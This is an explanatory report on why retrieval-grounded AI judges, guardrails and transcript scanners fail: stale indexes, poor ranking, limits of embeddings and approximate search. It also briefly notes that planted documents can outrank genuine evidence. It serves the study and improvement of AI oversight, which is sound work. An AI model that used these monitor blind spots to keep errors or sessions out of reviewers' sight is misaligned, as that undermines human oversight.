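# Reliability of retrieval-grounded tools for monitoring and evaluating AI systems

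## What retrieval-grounded monitoring and evaluation tools are

Retrieval-grounded monitoring and evaluation tools are programs that check an AI system's work by looking up information and using it to reach a verdict. An automated fact-checker searches the web for evidence about a chatbot's statement. A moderation system compares a new post with old posts that people have already labelled. A safety team with a hundred thousand records of AI sessions uses search to pick the few hundred it will read. In most of these tools, a second language model, called the judge, gives the verdict, though a simpler classifier can do this instead. Grounding a verdict means basing it on a text that other people can read, rather than on what the judge learned in training.

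### Why a judge's own memory is not enough

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights and correct it as they would in a book, and the training data end at some date. Suppose Ruritania (an invented country) raises its tourist visa fee from $60 to $75 on 1 July, and in September an assistant tells a traveller that the visa costs $60. If the assistant's training data stop in the spring, those of the model judging its answer may well stop then too, in which case the judge will miss the error.

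Models cannot recall every fact, even when the facts have not changed. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which shows how often a model guesses when it should have declined. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4%, so a judge built on a current model can usually decline instead of guessing. But a judge that declines leaves the traveller's fee unchecked.

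Adding judges helps less than one would expect, because language models tend to be wrong about the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is larger among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that it grows with capability. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the errors of ten judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. (The textbook correction for correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.) A retrieved source, such as a page on the ministry's website, can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons than the models are.

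Other errors can't be detected from general knowledge alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an estimate. A judge given only this reply passed it all three times, understandably, because it reads like a careful answer. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, since one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

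Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source text on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it doesn't flag (0.5 is chance). The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest did not close the gap. The experimenters supplied the right text, but a retrieval tool has to find it, so these figures show the benefit of grounding when retrieval succeeds.

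Putting a text in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that a judge model will base its verdict on it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judge models to grade answers against a supplied reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. The judges still only had to check whether the answer matched the reference. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because the model kept grading by what it had learned in training. The later GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every question set.

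### From claim to verdict

In the visa fee example, the tool takes the assistant's reply and extracts a claim it can check, that a Ruritanian tourist visa costs $60. It turns the claim into a query, such as "Ruritania tourist visa fee", and sends the query to an index, which is a stored, searchable copy of a collection of pages. Somebody made that copy at a particular time and refreshes it from time to time. This is also true of web search, since a search engine searches its own copy of the web.

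The retriever takes a query, scores the passages in the index, and returns results in order of score. Older retrievers count the words that the query and passage share, giving rare words more weight. Newer ones convert each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and compare the query's list with each passage's. Either way, the score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether it is true or up to date.

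The ranked list can be very long, and the judge gets only the top of it, often five or ten passages, which make up the evidence packet. Suppose the packet includes the ministry's notice of 1 July. The judge compares the claim with the notice and returns the verdict "refuted". The other possible verdicts are "supported" and "not enough information", the last of which counts as an abstention. Some newer systems loosen the fixed order of steps. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FIRE, in which the judge can request another search when its confidence is low.

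*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gave this retrieve-then-verify design its standard form. Vlachos and Riedel had made an earlier attempt in 2014, but they collected only 106 claims from fact-checking websites, while FEVER supplied 185,445. FEVER also required systems to find their own evidence in Wikipedia, whereas earlier tests of textual inference had supplied the passage to compare with each claim. Its baseline program chose the articles closest to the claim, then the closest sentences in them, and then classified the claim. Finding the evidence can be hard because the claim may not contain the words needed to search for it. For example, a sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

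Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the wider technique its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model to an index of 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and argued that people can inspect and revise this kind of memory. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked the model who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. With the matching index, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 index, it correctly named only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Lewis and colleagues emphasized that replacing the index updates the system without retraining, but the same result shows that an outdated index can lead the model to answer questions about recent facts incorrectly.

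### Three kinds of tool

Tools on this pattern differ in what they look up, and what a bad lookup does depends on it.

Fact-checking tools look up evidence about a claim, as in the visa example. If the evidence is missing or out of date, the tool either abstains or misjudges the claim.

Other tools look up the standard to judge by, which may be a rule or a past case. *ShieldAgent* (2025), for example, is a guardrail that uses rules. A guardrail is a model that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs for unsafe content. *ShieldAgent* compares each of an AI agent's actions with a stored set of safety rules and returns a safe-or-unsafe flag, a list of the rules that the action breaks, and an explanation.

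Past cases come from a precedent library, which stores them with their labels. An early tool of this kind, *Class-RAG* (2024), retrieves the safe and unsafe examples nearest to a new prompt and gives them to a classifier along with the prompt. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does the same for whole sessions of AI agents. It finds sessions with similar content, reorders them by how well the setting, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour match, and gives the best matches to the judge, each with written reasoning.

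*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that relies most heavily on retrieval. This moderation system, developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, uses no language model after the retrieval step. It fetches the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000 and gives the new post the most common label among those that resemble it closely enough. A post with no close match goes to a human reviewer. When the platform changes its policy, staff relabel cases in the library, which changes the system's verdicts. However, when there are close matches, no judge reviews them and could notice a bad set of precedents.

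The remaining kind of tool retrieves the material it will judge. AI agents produce transcripts, which record the messages, tool calls and results of a session, and there are far too many for people to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide whose contributors come largely from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the word "scanner" for any automated method of detecting a pattern in transcripts, from a keyword match to a language model. It also describes using retrieval to query a whole database of transcripts. If the search misses a session, the tool gives no verdict on it rather than a wrong one, and nothing in the output marks the gap. The guide's own keyword scanner, for example, missed refusals that were worded in unexpected ways.

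### Recall, precision and abstention

Two numbers describe how good a ranked list is, both for a chosen cut-off k, the number of results that count:

- Recall at k is the share of all relevant items in the collection that appear among the first k results.
- Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant.

Suppose the index holds four passages that state the Ruritanian fee, and two of them appear in the first five results. Recall at 5 is 2/4, or 0.5, and precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.4. If three of the four appear in the first ten results, recall at 10 rises to 0.75 while precision at 10 drops to 0.3. A longer packet usually contains more of the evidence but also more irrelevant passages.

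On SciFact, a set of 1,409 scientific claims, Usmanova and colleagues found that a simple word-matching retriever had a recall of 0.22 in its top 5 results, 0.49 in its top 10 and 0.81 in its top 20. A judge given only the top 5 results would miss most of the evidence.

Both numbers depend on what counts as relevant. The two passages in the top five might be old pages that give a fee of $60, while the two further down give the current fee of $75. Recall at 5 would still be 0.5, but the packet would support the wrong fee. If only the passages with the current fee counted as relevant, recall at 5 would be zero.

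Scoring relies on reference evidence, the passages that human annotators marked as settling a claim, but annotators miss some relevant passages. Thorne and colleagues had experts redo 1% of the FEVER data with no time limit. Of the passages the ordinary annotators had marked, 95% were on the experts' list, but the annotators had found only 72% of the passages on that list. A system that found a sound passage outside the reference evidence therefore lost precision. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition on the same data, reports that the organisers had such passages annotated and added to the test set to address this problem.

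A tool abstains when nothing in the packet settles the claim. The evidence may not exist, or the retriever may have missed it, and the verdict is the same in both cases. FEVER annotators, by contrast, used "not enough information" to mean that nothing in Wikipedia settled the claim. They had instructions to choose that label for "Shakira is Canadian" if all they had was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

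### The question in dispute

An index is stale when its copy of a page was accurate when made but is now out of date, as when a copy from May still lists the fee at $60. Ranking is poor when the passage that settles the claim is placed below others that merely resemble the query, for instance twelfth when the packet holds five. Recall is low when the results omit much of the relevant material, perhaps because the ministry's notice uses the term "consular charges" and the retriever does not connect it with a visa fee. In all three cases, a judge could read its packet correctly and still approve the $60 figure.

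A checker built on retrieval can fail when its retrieval fails, as it did in one case reported in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026). The researchers gave LLM judges answers that cited outdated internet standards, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its replacement. With only these texts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, it caught 1 of 24, though it still had the same texts. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 17 to 9. A warning that the record was incomplete brought back most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, so the size of the drop depends on the judge and on how the tool presents what it found.

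Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced the retrieved passages with the reference evidence. The opposing view is that a good judge can make up for many retrieval errors by abstaining or searching again, and that many errors arise after retrieval, when the judge misreads or overrides a sound text, as GPT-4o did with its reference answers.

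A verdict can be right even when the lookup was wrong. The FEVER baseline labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when the scoring also required the correct evidence. Testers can separate lookup errors from later errors by using frozen retrieval, which gives every system the same saved search results. Any difference in the verdicts must then come from what happens after the lookup.

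## Why retrieval returns outdated, badly ranked or incomplete results

A retriever ranks stored copies of texts by how closely they resemble the query, so it can work as designed and still give the judge the wrong texts.

### How word matching and embeddings score a passage

Most word-matching retrievers use BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s. Each word in the query has a weight of roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the index and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words weigh more. A passage earns the weight of every query word it contains. Repeating a word helps less and less: in a passage of average length, a word that occurs f times earns its weight multiplied by

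f(a + 1) / (f + a)

where a is a setting. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, set a to 0.9. One occurrence then multiplies the weight by 1, two multiply it by 1.31, and even a hundred multiply it by less than 1.9. BM25 also marks down long passages, which contain more words by chance.

Suppose an index of a million passages has "Ruritania" in 200 of them, "visa" in 10,000, "tourist" in 20,000 and "fee" in 50,000. With natural logarithms, the weights are about 8.5, 4.6, 3.9 and 3.0. For the query "Ruritania tourist visa fee", an old travel blog that uses each word once scores 20.0. The ministry's notice, "Consular charges for visitors to Ruritania", shares only the country's name with the query and scores 8.5. Any page that contains "Ruritania" and "visa", whatever its topic, scores at least 13.1 and also outranks the notice.

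Dense retrieval compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, typically a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers. A passage's score is usually the dot product of its vector and the query's, computed by multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding up the results. Training moves questions closer to the passages that answer them, so "consular charges" should end up near "visa fee".

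Embedding search can also retrieve documents about a similar but different subject. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of iced tea and black tea, where a query for one can fetch documents about the other. Similarly, last year's fee page, or a neighbouring country's, may score almost the same as the page that settles the claim. Embedding models also have a maximum input length. Wikum and colleagues cut documents off at 512 tokens (word pieces) for the larger of their two single-vector models, so a fee stated after that point would not affect the vector.

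Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, measured how much each method depends on wording by replacing items in the documents of a small search task with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Alibaba's embedding model, Qwen3 Embed, fell by 38.9%. With ordinary wording, neither method is reliably better. Wikum and colleagues compared BM25 with a Qwen3 model on 19 established datasets. The Qwen3 model did better on 11 and BM25 on 8.

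Hybrid retrieval runs both methods and merges their lists, an approach Weller and colleagues recommend to developers, according to VentureBeat. A common merging method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. This usually helps, but it favours passages that do moderately well on both lists. If the notice comes 3rd on the dense list and 200th on the BM25 list, it gets 0.020 points. A page that comes 20th on both gets 0.025, so the merged list can place a notice too low even when one retriever had found it.

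### How a low rank becomes a missing passage

If the packet holds ten passages, a notice ranked twelfth is left out. A longer packet could include it, and would have helped on SciFact, but packets are often limited by total length, so the size of each passage matters too. A packet of 2,000 words has room for twenty passages of 100 words or four of 500. Duplicates also take up room. If six news sites print the same agency report about the old fee, the six copies get nearly identical scores and can fill six of the ten places.

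Rankings also get worse as a collection grows. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of outscoring the notice. About one passage will then outscore it in an index of 100,000, and about a hundred in an index of ten million. S and colleagues tested this effect, known as drowning, by adding a million web passages to SciFact, a collection of about 5,000 documents. The share of relevant documents that single-vector models placed in the top ten fell by roughly 20%, even though the added passages came from an unrelated dataset. A retriever that passes its tests on a small sample of a company's documents may therefore do noticeably worse on the full archive.

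Many systems fetch about a hundred passages, then rerank them with a slower model that processes the query and each passage together. Rerankers can be very accurate. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, 46 documents and 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it matched every query to the right documents. However, a reranker can only reorder what the first search returned.

People can also plant documents in a collection, worded so that they outrank the genuine evidence.

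### Sets of documents that no query can retrieve

Better training cannot remove every ranking error, because a vector of fixed length can express only a limited number of rankings. For example, in two dimensions, four documents could sit on a circle at north, east, south and west, with each query represented as a direction. The two documents nearest to a query are always neighbours, such as north and east, so no query returns north and south as its top two results. Moving the documents around the circle doesn't help, because two of the six possible pairs are never neighbours in any arrangement.

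Weller and colleagues proved a result of this kind for any number of dimensions. Suppose that an index holds n documents and that for every possible set of k documents there must be a query that scores all k above all the others, by a gap of at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

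The proof limits how many query vectors fit into the space. Any two different sets need query vectors at least 2γ apart, because each set contains a document that the other lacks, and the two queries must rank those documents in opposite orders. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of a small one, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d sets. If d stays fixed while the collection grows, there will eventually be sets that no query can rank at the top with the required gap.

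How much this matters depends on k and the gap. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, embeddings of a million documents need at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair and 52 to retrieve every possible set of ten. For ten billion documents, the minimum for sets of ten rises only to 90. Embedding models have far more dimensions, so the theorem alone is not a problem for a fact-checker that receives ten passages.

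For larger sets, Weller and colleagues list much higher numbers, such as 3,296 dimensions for sets of a thousand from a million documents. Those numbers call for caution, because Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the largest gap that can be guaranteed for every set of k is about 1/√k, however many dimensions there are. For sets of a thousand this is about 0.03, so no embedding could guarantee the gap of 0.2. They also proved that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible gap grows in proportion to k log(n/k), so it rises only slowly with the size of the collection, n.

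To be able to return every possible set of k documents, an embedding model needs about 2k dimensions, even if relevant documents only have to outscore the rest by a tiny margin. About 2k dimensions are also enough for a collection of any size, although the vectors may then need unlimited numerical precision. A model with 1,024 dimensions therefore cannot return every possible set of 600 documents. A search that should return hundreds of transcripts comes closer to this limit than a fact-checker does, but a reviewer would ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

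### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles that each list fewer than 50 things a person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two profiles match. All the answers come from the same 46 of the 50,000 profiles. Those 46 form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

The table gives the percentage of relevant profiles that each retriever placed in its first 2, 10 and 100 results.

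| Retriever | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever (single-vector) | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embed (single-vector) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embed (single-vector) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

BM25 does well because the word in the query appears in the right profiles. A multi-vector model preserves some of the same information about individual words because it keeps a separate vector for each token, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the match scores. Promptriever had the best results among single-vector models, but even a perfect reranker working on the first hundred profiles it returned would miss 81% of the answers.

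Later evidence is against Weller and colleagues' view that these scores are mainly due to the limited number of dimensions. S and colleagues pointed out that five dimensions are enough in principle to represent LIMIT, because each query has only two relevant documents. Wikum and colleagues then took the document vectors that real models produce and used an optimisation method to search directly for a query vector that would rank the right documents first. On LIMIT, they found one for every query. The document vectors were therefore usable, but the Qwen3 model they tested turned the queries into the wrong vectors, and its top two results included only 1.5% of the relevant documents.

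The same was true of more realistic data. On nearly all of the 20 datasets that Wikum and colleagues examined, suitable query vectors could have retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while the models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than half. (These figures count only as many results as there are relevant documents, which is a strict cut-off.)

Studies disagree on how far training can close the gap. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about other things people like, and it still placed at most 2.8% of the answers in its top ten. S and colleagues raised the same measure from about 1% to about 40% by training on a random portion of the LIMIT data. The difference in training data may explain part of the disagreement. In the experiment by Wikum and colleagues, a Qwen3 model learned all 700 training queries perfectly but placed only 6.8% of the answers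 to the other 300 in its top two. A multi-vector model trained on the same queries placed 99.8% of them there.

Training a model on unusual data can also make it perform worse on other data. After S and colleagues trained single-vector models on LIMIT-like data, the models' recall in the top 100 dropped by more than 40% on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches. The drop was about 1% for multi-vector models, but these need larger indexes and are slower at scoring.

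Two other results from 2026 suggest that the choice of architecture matters. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed retrieval tasks for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size suffice. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) used LIMIT to test models that generate a document's identifier instead of comparing vectors, with the mixed result its title describes.

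LIMIT is artificial, and few encyclopedia passages consist of 48 unrelated facts. A long transcript of an AI agent's session is more like a LIMIT profile, because it can contain dozens of unrelated actions, only one of which interests the reviewer. A search tool that stores each transcript as a single vector could well fail in the same way.

### What approximate search leaves out

Comparing the query with every vector in a large index would take too long, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. This examines only part of the collection, so it can also miss passages that an exact search would have ranked near the top. The most common method, HNSW, links each vector to others nearby. A search starts at one vector, moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the query, and stops when no link leads closer. Another family of methods, IVF, sorts the vectors into clusters and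 searches only the clusters nearest to the query.

Engineers measure this loss by the overlap between the approximate results and the exact ones. They also call this overlap "recall", although it doesn't measure whether the results are relevant. They usually adjust an index until the average overlap reaches a target such as 0.99, but individual queries can still fall short. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) showed that in indexes that met the 0.99 target for the top 100 results, between 5.0% and 19.2% of queries fell below it, which means that each lost at least two of the hundred.

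Results were much worse when Loh and Lee tuned the indexes on data that did not resemble the queries. They tuned on stored items, as one must without a record of past queries, and then sent real queries. Between 51.4% and 99.6% of these missed the target. In the worst case they report, an IVF index that searched for images by text returned on average only 37% of the true top ten. Tuning on 1,000 real queries brought most of the indexes back to the usual level.

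Updating an index can also make retrieval worse. Loh and Lee updated one IVF index five times, each time adding 10% new data and deleting the oldest 10%, and the share of queries below target rose from 13.5% to 22.3%.

These losses may not matter much for the final answer. Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, reduced the overlap from 1.0 to 0.4 by swapping nearest passages for slightly more distant ones. When a language model answered questions from these passages, the answers' grades changed by less than 1% on three question-answering datasets. In a large collection, many passages are about equally close to the query, so the replacements were usually about as good as the originals. Loh and Lee accept that missing some neighbours does little harm when results are interchangeable.

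But the argument is weaker when a checker needs one particular passage, as checkers often do. Ten blog posts about Ruritanian visas are interchangeable, but none of them can replace the ministry's notice. A few such cases would barely change the average grade over a whole dataset. Dimitropoulos also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which systems with similar average overlap produced noticeably different answers, because some did very badly on a minority of hard queries.

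Compression can reduce retrieval quality more than approximate search does. Many systems quantize their vectors or models, storing each number with fewer bits. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that HNSW, an approximate search method, caused no measurable loss of quality in the top 10 or 20 results, while reducing each number in the index to 8 bits lowered quality by about 8% to 18%. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing models changed the first search result for 14% to 46% of queries, even though the models classified as accurately as before. The first result is certain to stay in place only if its lead over the second is more than twice the largest rounding error. If two passages score 0.812 and 0.809 and rounding can shift each score by 0.002, they may trade places. Such a swap matters little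 in a packet of ten passages unless it replaces the tenth with the eleventh.

### When a verdict needs several passages

Some claims need more than one piece of evidence. To check that Ruritania raised its visa fee by a quarter on 1 July, a judge needs the old fee, the new fee and the date of the change, which may be in three different passages. If the retriever finds each passage 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With five passages, the figure is about 33%. To find all three 90% of the time, the retriever would have to find each one about 96.5% of the time.

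Retrieval failures are rarely independent in practice. If all three passages use the ministry's term "consular charges", a query about visa fees may miss all of them at once. Because the misses coincide, the chance of a complete packet is then higher than 51%, though it can never exceed 80%. If the packet has room for only a few passages, including one makes it harder to fit another, and the chance can drop as low as 40%. Average recall is 0.8 in all these cases, so it does not show how often the judge receives all three passages.

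Missing results affect some tools more than others. The moderation system at Xiaohongshu takes the most common label among up to 16 similar cases, so missing one case should seldom change its decision. But a claim that depends on three separate facts can't be fully checked if retrieval misses one of them.

### How an index falls behind

All of these calculations assume that the stored copies are still accurate. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000) worked out how quickly copies become outdated. They define the freshness of an index as the share of its copies that match the live pages, and they assume that each page changes at random moments at an average rate λ (a Poisson process). This assumption fitted the data they collected from 270 websites over more than four months. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*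 (2025) models page changes the same way.

Under this assumption, the chance that a copy still matches its page t days after the crawler's visit is e^(−λt). (A crawler is the program that visits pages and copies them.) If the crawler returns every T days, the average of this chance over the whole interval is

freshness = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Suppose pages change at a rate of 1% a day (λ = 0.01). With a refresh every 30 days, about 14% of the index is stale on average (freshness is 0.864). The stale share is about 34% with a quarterly refresh, 3% with a weekly one and 0.5% with a daily one. When λT is small, where T is the refresh interval, the stale share is roughly λT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the staleness.

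Outdated copies compound the losses from ranking. If 86% of copies are current and the retriever finds each needed passage 80% of the time, the judge receives a current copy of a given passage 69% of the time. If the judge needs three passages, it receives current copies of all three 33% of the time, again assuming independence.

The formula assumes visits at regular intervals. Cho and Garcia-Molina also considered a crawler that picks a random page each time, which is roughly what happens when a system refreshes pages only as users request them. Freshness is then 1/(1 + λT), where T is the average interval. In the monthly example, this leaves 23% of the index stale instead of 14% with the same number of visits.

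An average over the whole index also hides large differences between pages. With monthly visits, a page that changes about once a year is stale 4% of the time, and one that changes daily is stale 97% of the time. Visiting the fast-changing page more often can make the index worse.

Suppose a crawler can make two visits a month, divided between a page that changes daily and one that changes every hundred days. Visiting each page once gives an average freshness of 45%. Dividing the visits in proportion to the rates of change lowers the average to 7%, because almost every visit goes to a page that is out of date again the next day. Giving both visits to the slower page yields 46%, the best of the three. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes that the optimal policy may often ignore pages that change too frequently. That is sensible for a general search engine,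 but a checker may need those pages, such as price lists and service status pages.

Changes often come in batches, which the random model leaves out. Governments tend to change fees and rules on fixed dates. If Ruritania updates all its fee pages on 1 July and the crawler last visited on 20 June, every copy is wrong from 1 July until the next visit, whatever the long-run average. A tool can avoid this by fetching the live page once the search has found its address, although the old index still determines which addresses the search finds.

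Deleted and moved pages cause further errors. When a page does not load, the site may have removed it or may only be down for an hour, so a crawler may keep the old copy for a while. If the ministry moves its fee page to a new address, the old copy can therefore stay in the index, and the new page is missing until the crawler follows a link to it. Cho and Garcia-Molina cite a study of the search engines of their day in which up to 14% of links were broken and new pages took up to six months to appear.

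A company's private index can also keep outdated text. Suppose a document that used to fill ten passages now fills nine. An indexing program that overwrites passages by number will replace the first nine but leave the old tenth passage, which a search can still find.

Frequent refreshing does not help when the page itself is out of date. A two-year-old travel blog post that gives the fee as $60 has not changed, so the index holds an exact copy and the freshness formula counts it as fresh. Neither BM25 nor a dot product uses a page's date unless a developer adds a rule for it. Even then, if a blogger copies the old fee into a new post, the outdated fee gets a recent date.

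## The view that retrieval makes AI evaluators more reliable

Developers who give a judge a search tool generally know that indexes go stale and that rankings can be wrong. They argue that a judge without search is less reliable, because its training data are also out of date and it can't look up anything newer.

### The argument for letting a judge look things up

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary judge as a function J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation and C is whatever the developer supplies with it, such as a grading guide or a reference answer. If neither contains the deciding fact, the judge has to rely on its training. For example, if an AI agent reports that it repaired a file, the judge can't tell whether it did without inspecting the file. The judge may also mark down a sound answer because its approach is unfamiliar.

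Alternatively, a judge can work in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a search or opening a file, adds the result to its notes, and uses them to pick the next action, until it gives a verdict. Some developers fix the sequence of checks in advance, and others let the judge change its plan as results come in.

Supporters value retrieval mainly because the evidence doesn't come from the judge's memory. Suppose that when an assistant gets a fact wrong, a judge working from memory would make the same mistake 60% of the time and so miss the error. If a search finds a page with the correct fact 80% of the time, and the judge follows that page, an error gets through only when the search fails and the judge would also make the mistake. If the two are independent, this happens 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). They may not be independent, since the same old travel blog can be in the judge's training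 data and at the top of the search results. In the worst case, the judge would make the same mistake every time the search fails, and 20% of the errors would get through.

Developers can also update the retrieved evidence without retraining the judge. This should help most with facts that changed recently, because a model cannot recall a fact it never learned, whatever the prompt. If the tool saved its evidence, a reviewer who doubts a verdict can check the page it was based on.

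This argument implies more uniform gains than You and colleagues found when they compared five judges of this kind on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, a choice that often doesn't depend on a missing fact, and You and colleagues call for separate tests of how reliably a judge finds evidence.

### SAFE and its comparison with human annotators

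In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), one of the most widely used tools of this kind. An earlier tool, FActScore, split an AI's answer into single facts and compared each with a Wikipedia page, so it failed when the evidence was on another page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this but the actor's page does not, so FActScore counted a true statement as unsupported.

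SAFE searches Google instead. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each contain one fact.
2. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "the film" with the film's title.
3. It drops statements that have nothing to do with the question.
4. It writes a search query for each remaining statement and collects the results, by default five times.
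5. It decides whether the results support the statement.

The developers compared SAFE's verdicts on 16,011 facts with human annotators' labels from an earlier dataset. According to The Decoder, the two agreed on 72% of the facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times and the annotators 19 times. SAFE ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model, and cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators. The developers concluded that language model agents can rate facts at a "superhuman" level.

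Based on these figures, if SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of all the facts (72 + 0.28 × 76) and the annotators on about 77% (72 + 0.28 × 19). But they could agree and both be wrong, so 93% is optimistic.

The annotators, whose labels came from the FActScore data, could also use only preset Wikipedia pages, as Zhao and colleagues point out. An annotator who followed the instructions would have had to reject the statement about Hackford. Some of SAFE's lead must therefore come from its access to more sources. That supports the case for wider retrieval, but it doesn't show that SAFE judges evidence better than a person does. VentureBeat reported a related objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared the claim to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman.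 The developers had not tested SAFE against professional fact-checkers.

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test. They took 786 facts from AI-written biographies and had three people with full internet access check each one. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of the facts and FActScore on 70.0%. The two tools differ in more than their sources, but Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low score mainly to its narrow coverage. An evaluator that can search more sources does seem considerably more accurate, though 84.5% is well short of 93%.

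More searching did not always help, however. Zhao and colleagues also built a simpler tool, BAFE, which checks a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact. It agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of the facts. Each answer took 7 minutes and cost $0.07, compared with 28 minutes and $0.49 for SAFE. They attribute the difference to the quality of SAFE's search results. Google returns short snippets that often lack context, the five searches bring back many duplicates, and the excess material can distract the judge. But BAFE counts a fact as an error if neither source supports it, so when its search misses the right page, it can mark a true but obscure statement as the AI's mistake.

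### How much search adds to a well-prompted judge

None of these comparisons shows how well the same judge would have done without search. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. They then planted one to three errors, such as a wrong date, name or number, in one answer of each pair, and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. The judge had to pick the better answer, so guessing would score 50%. The answers were several sentences long and similar in style. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight.

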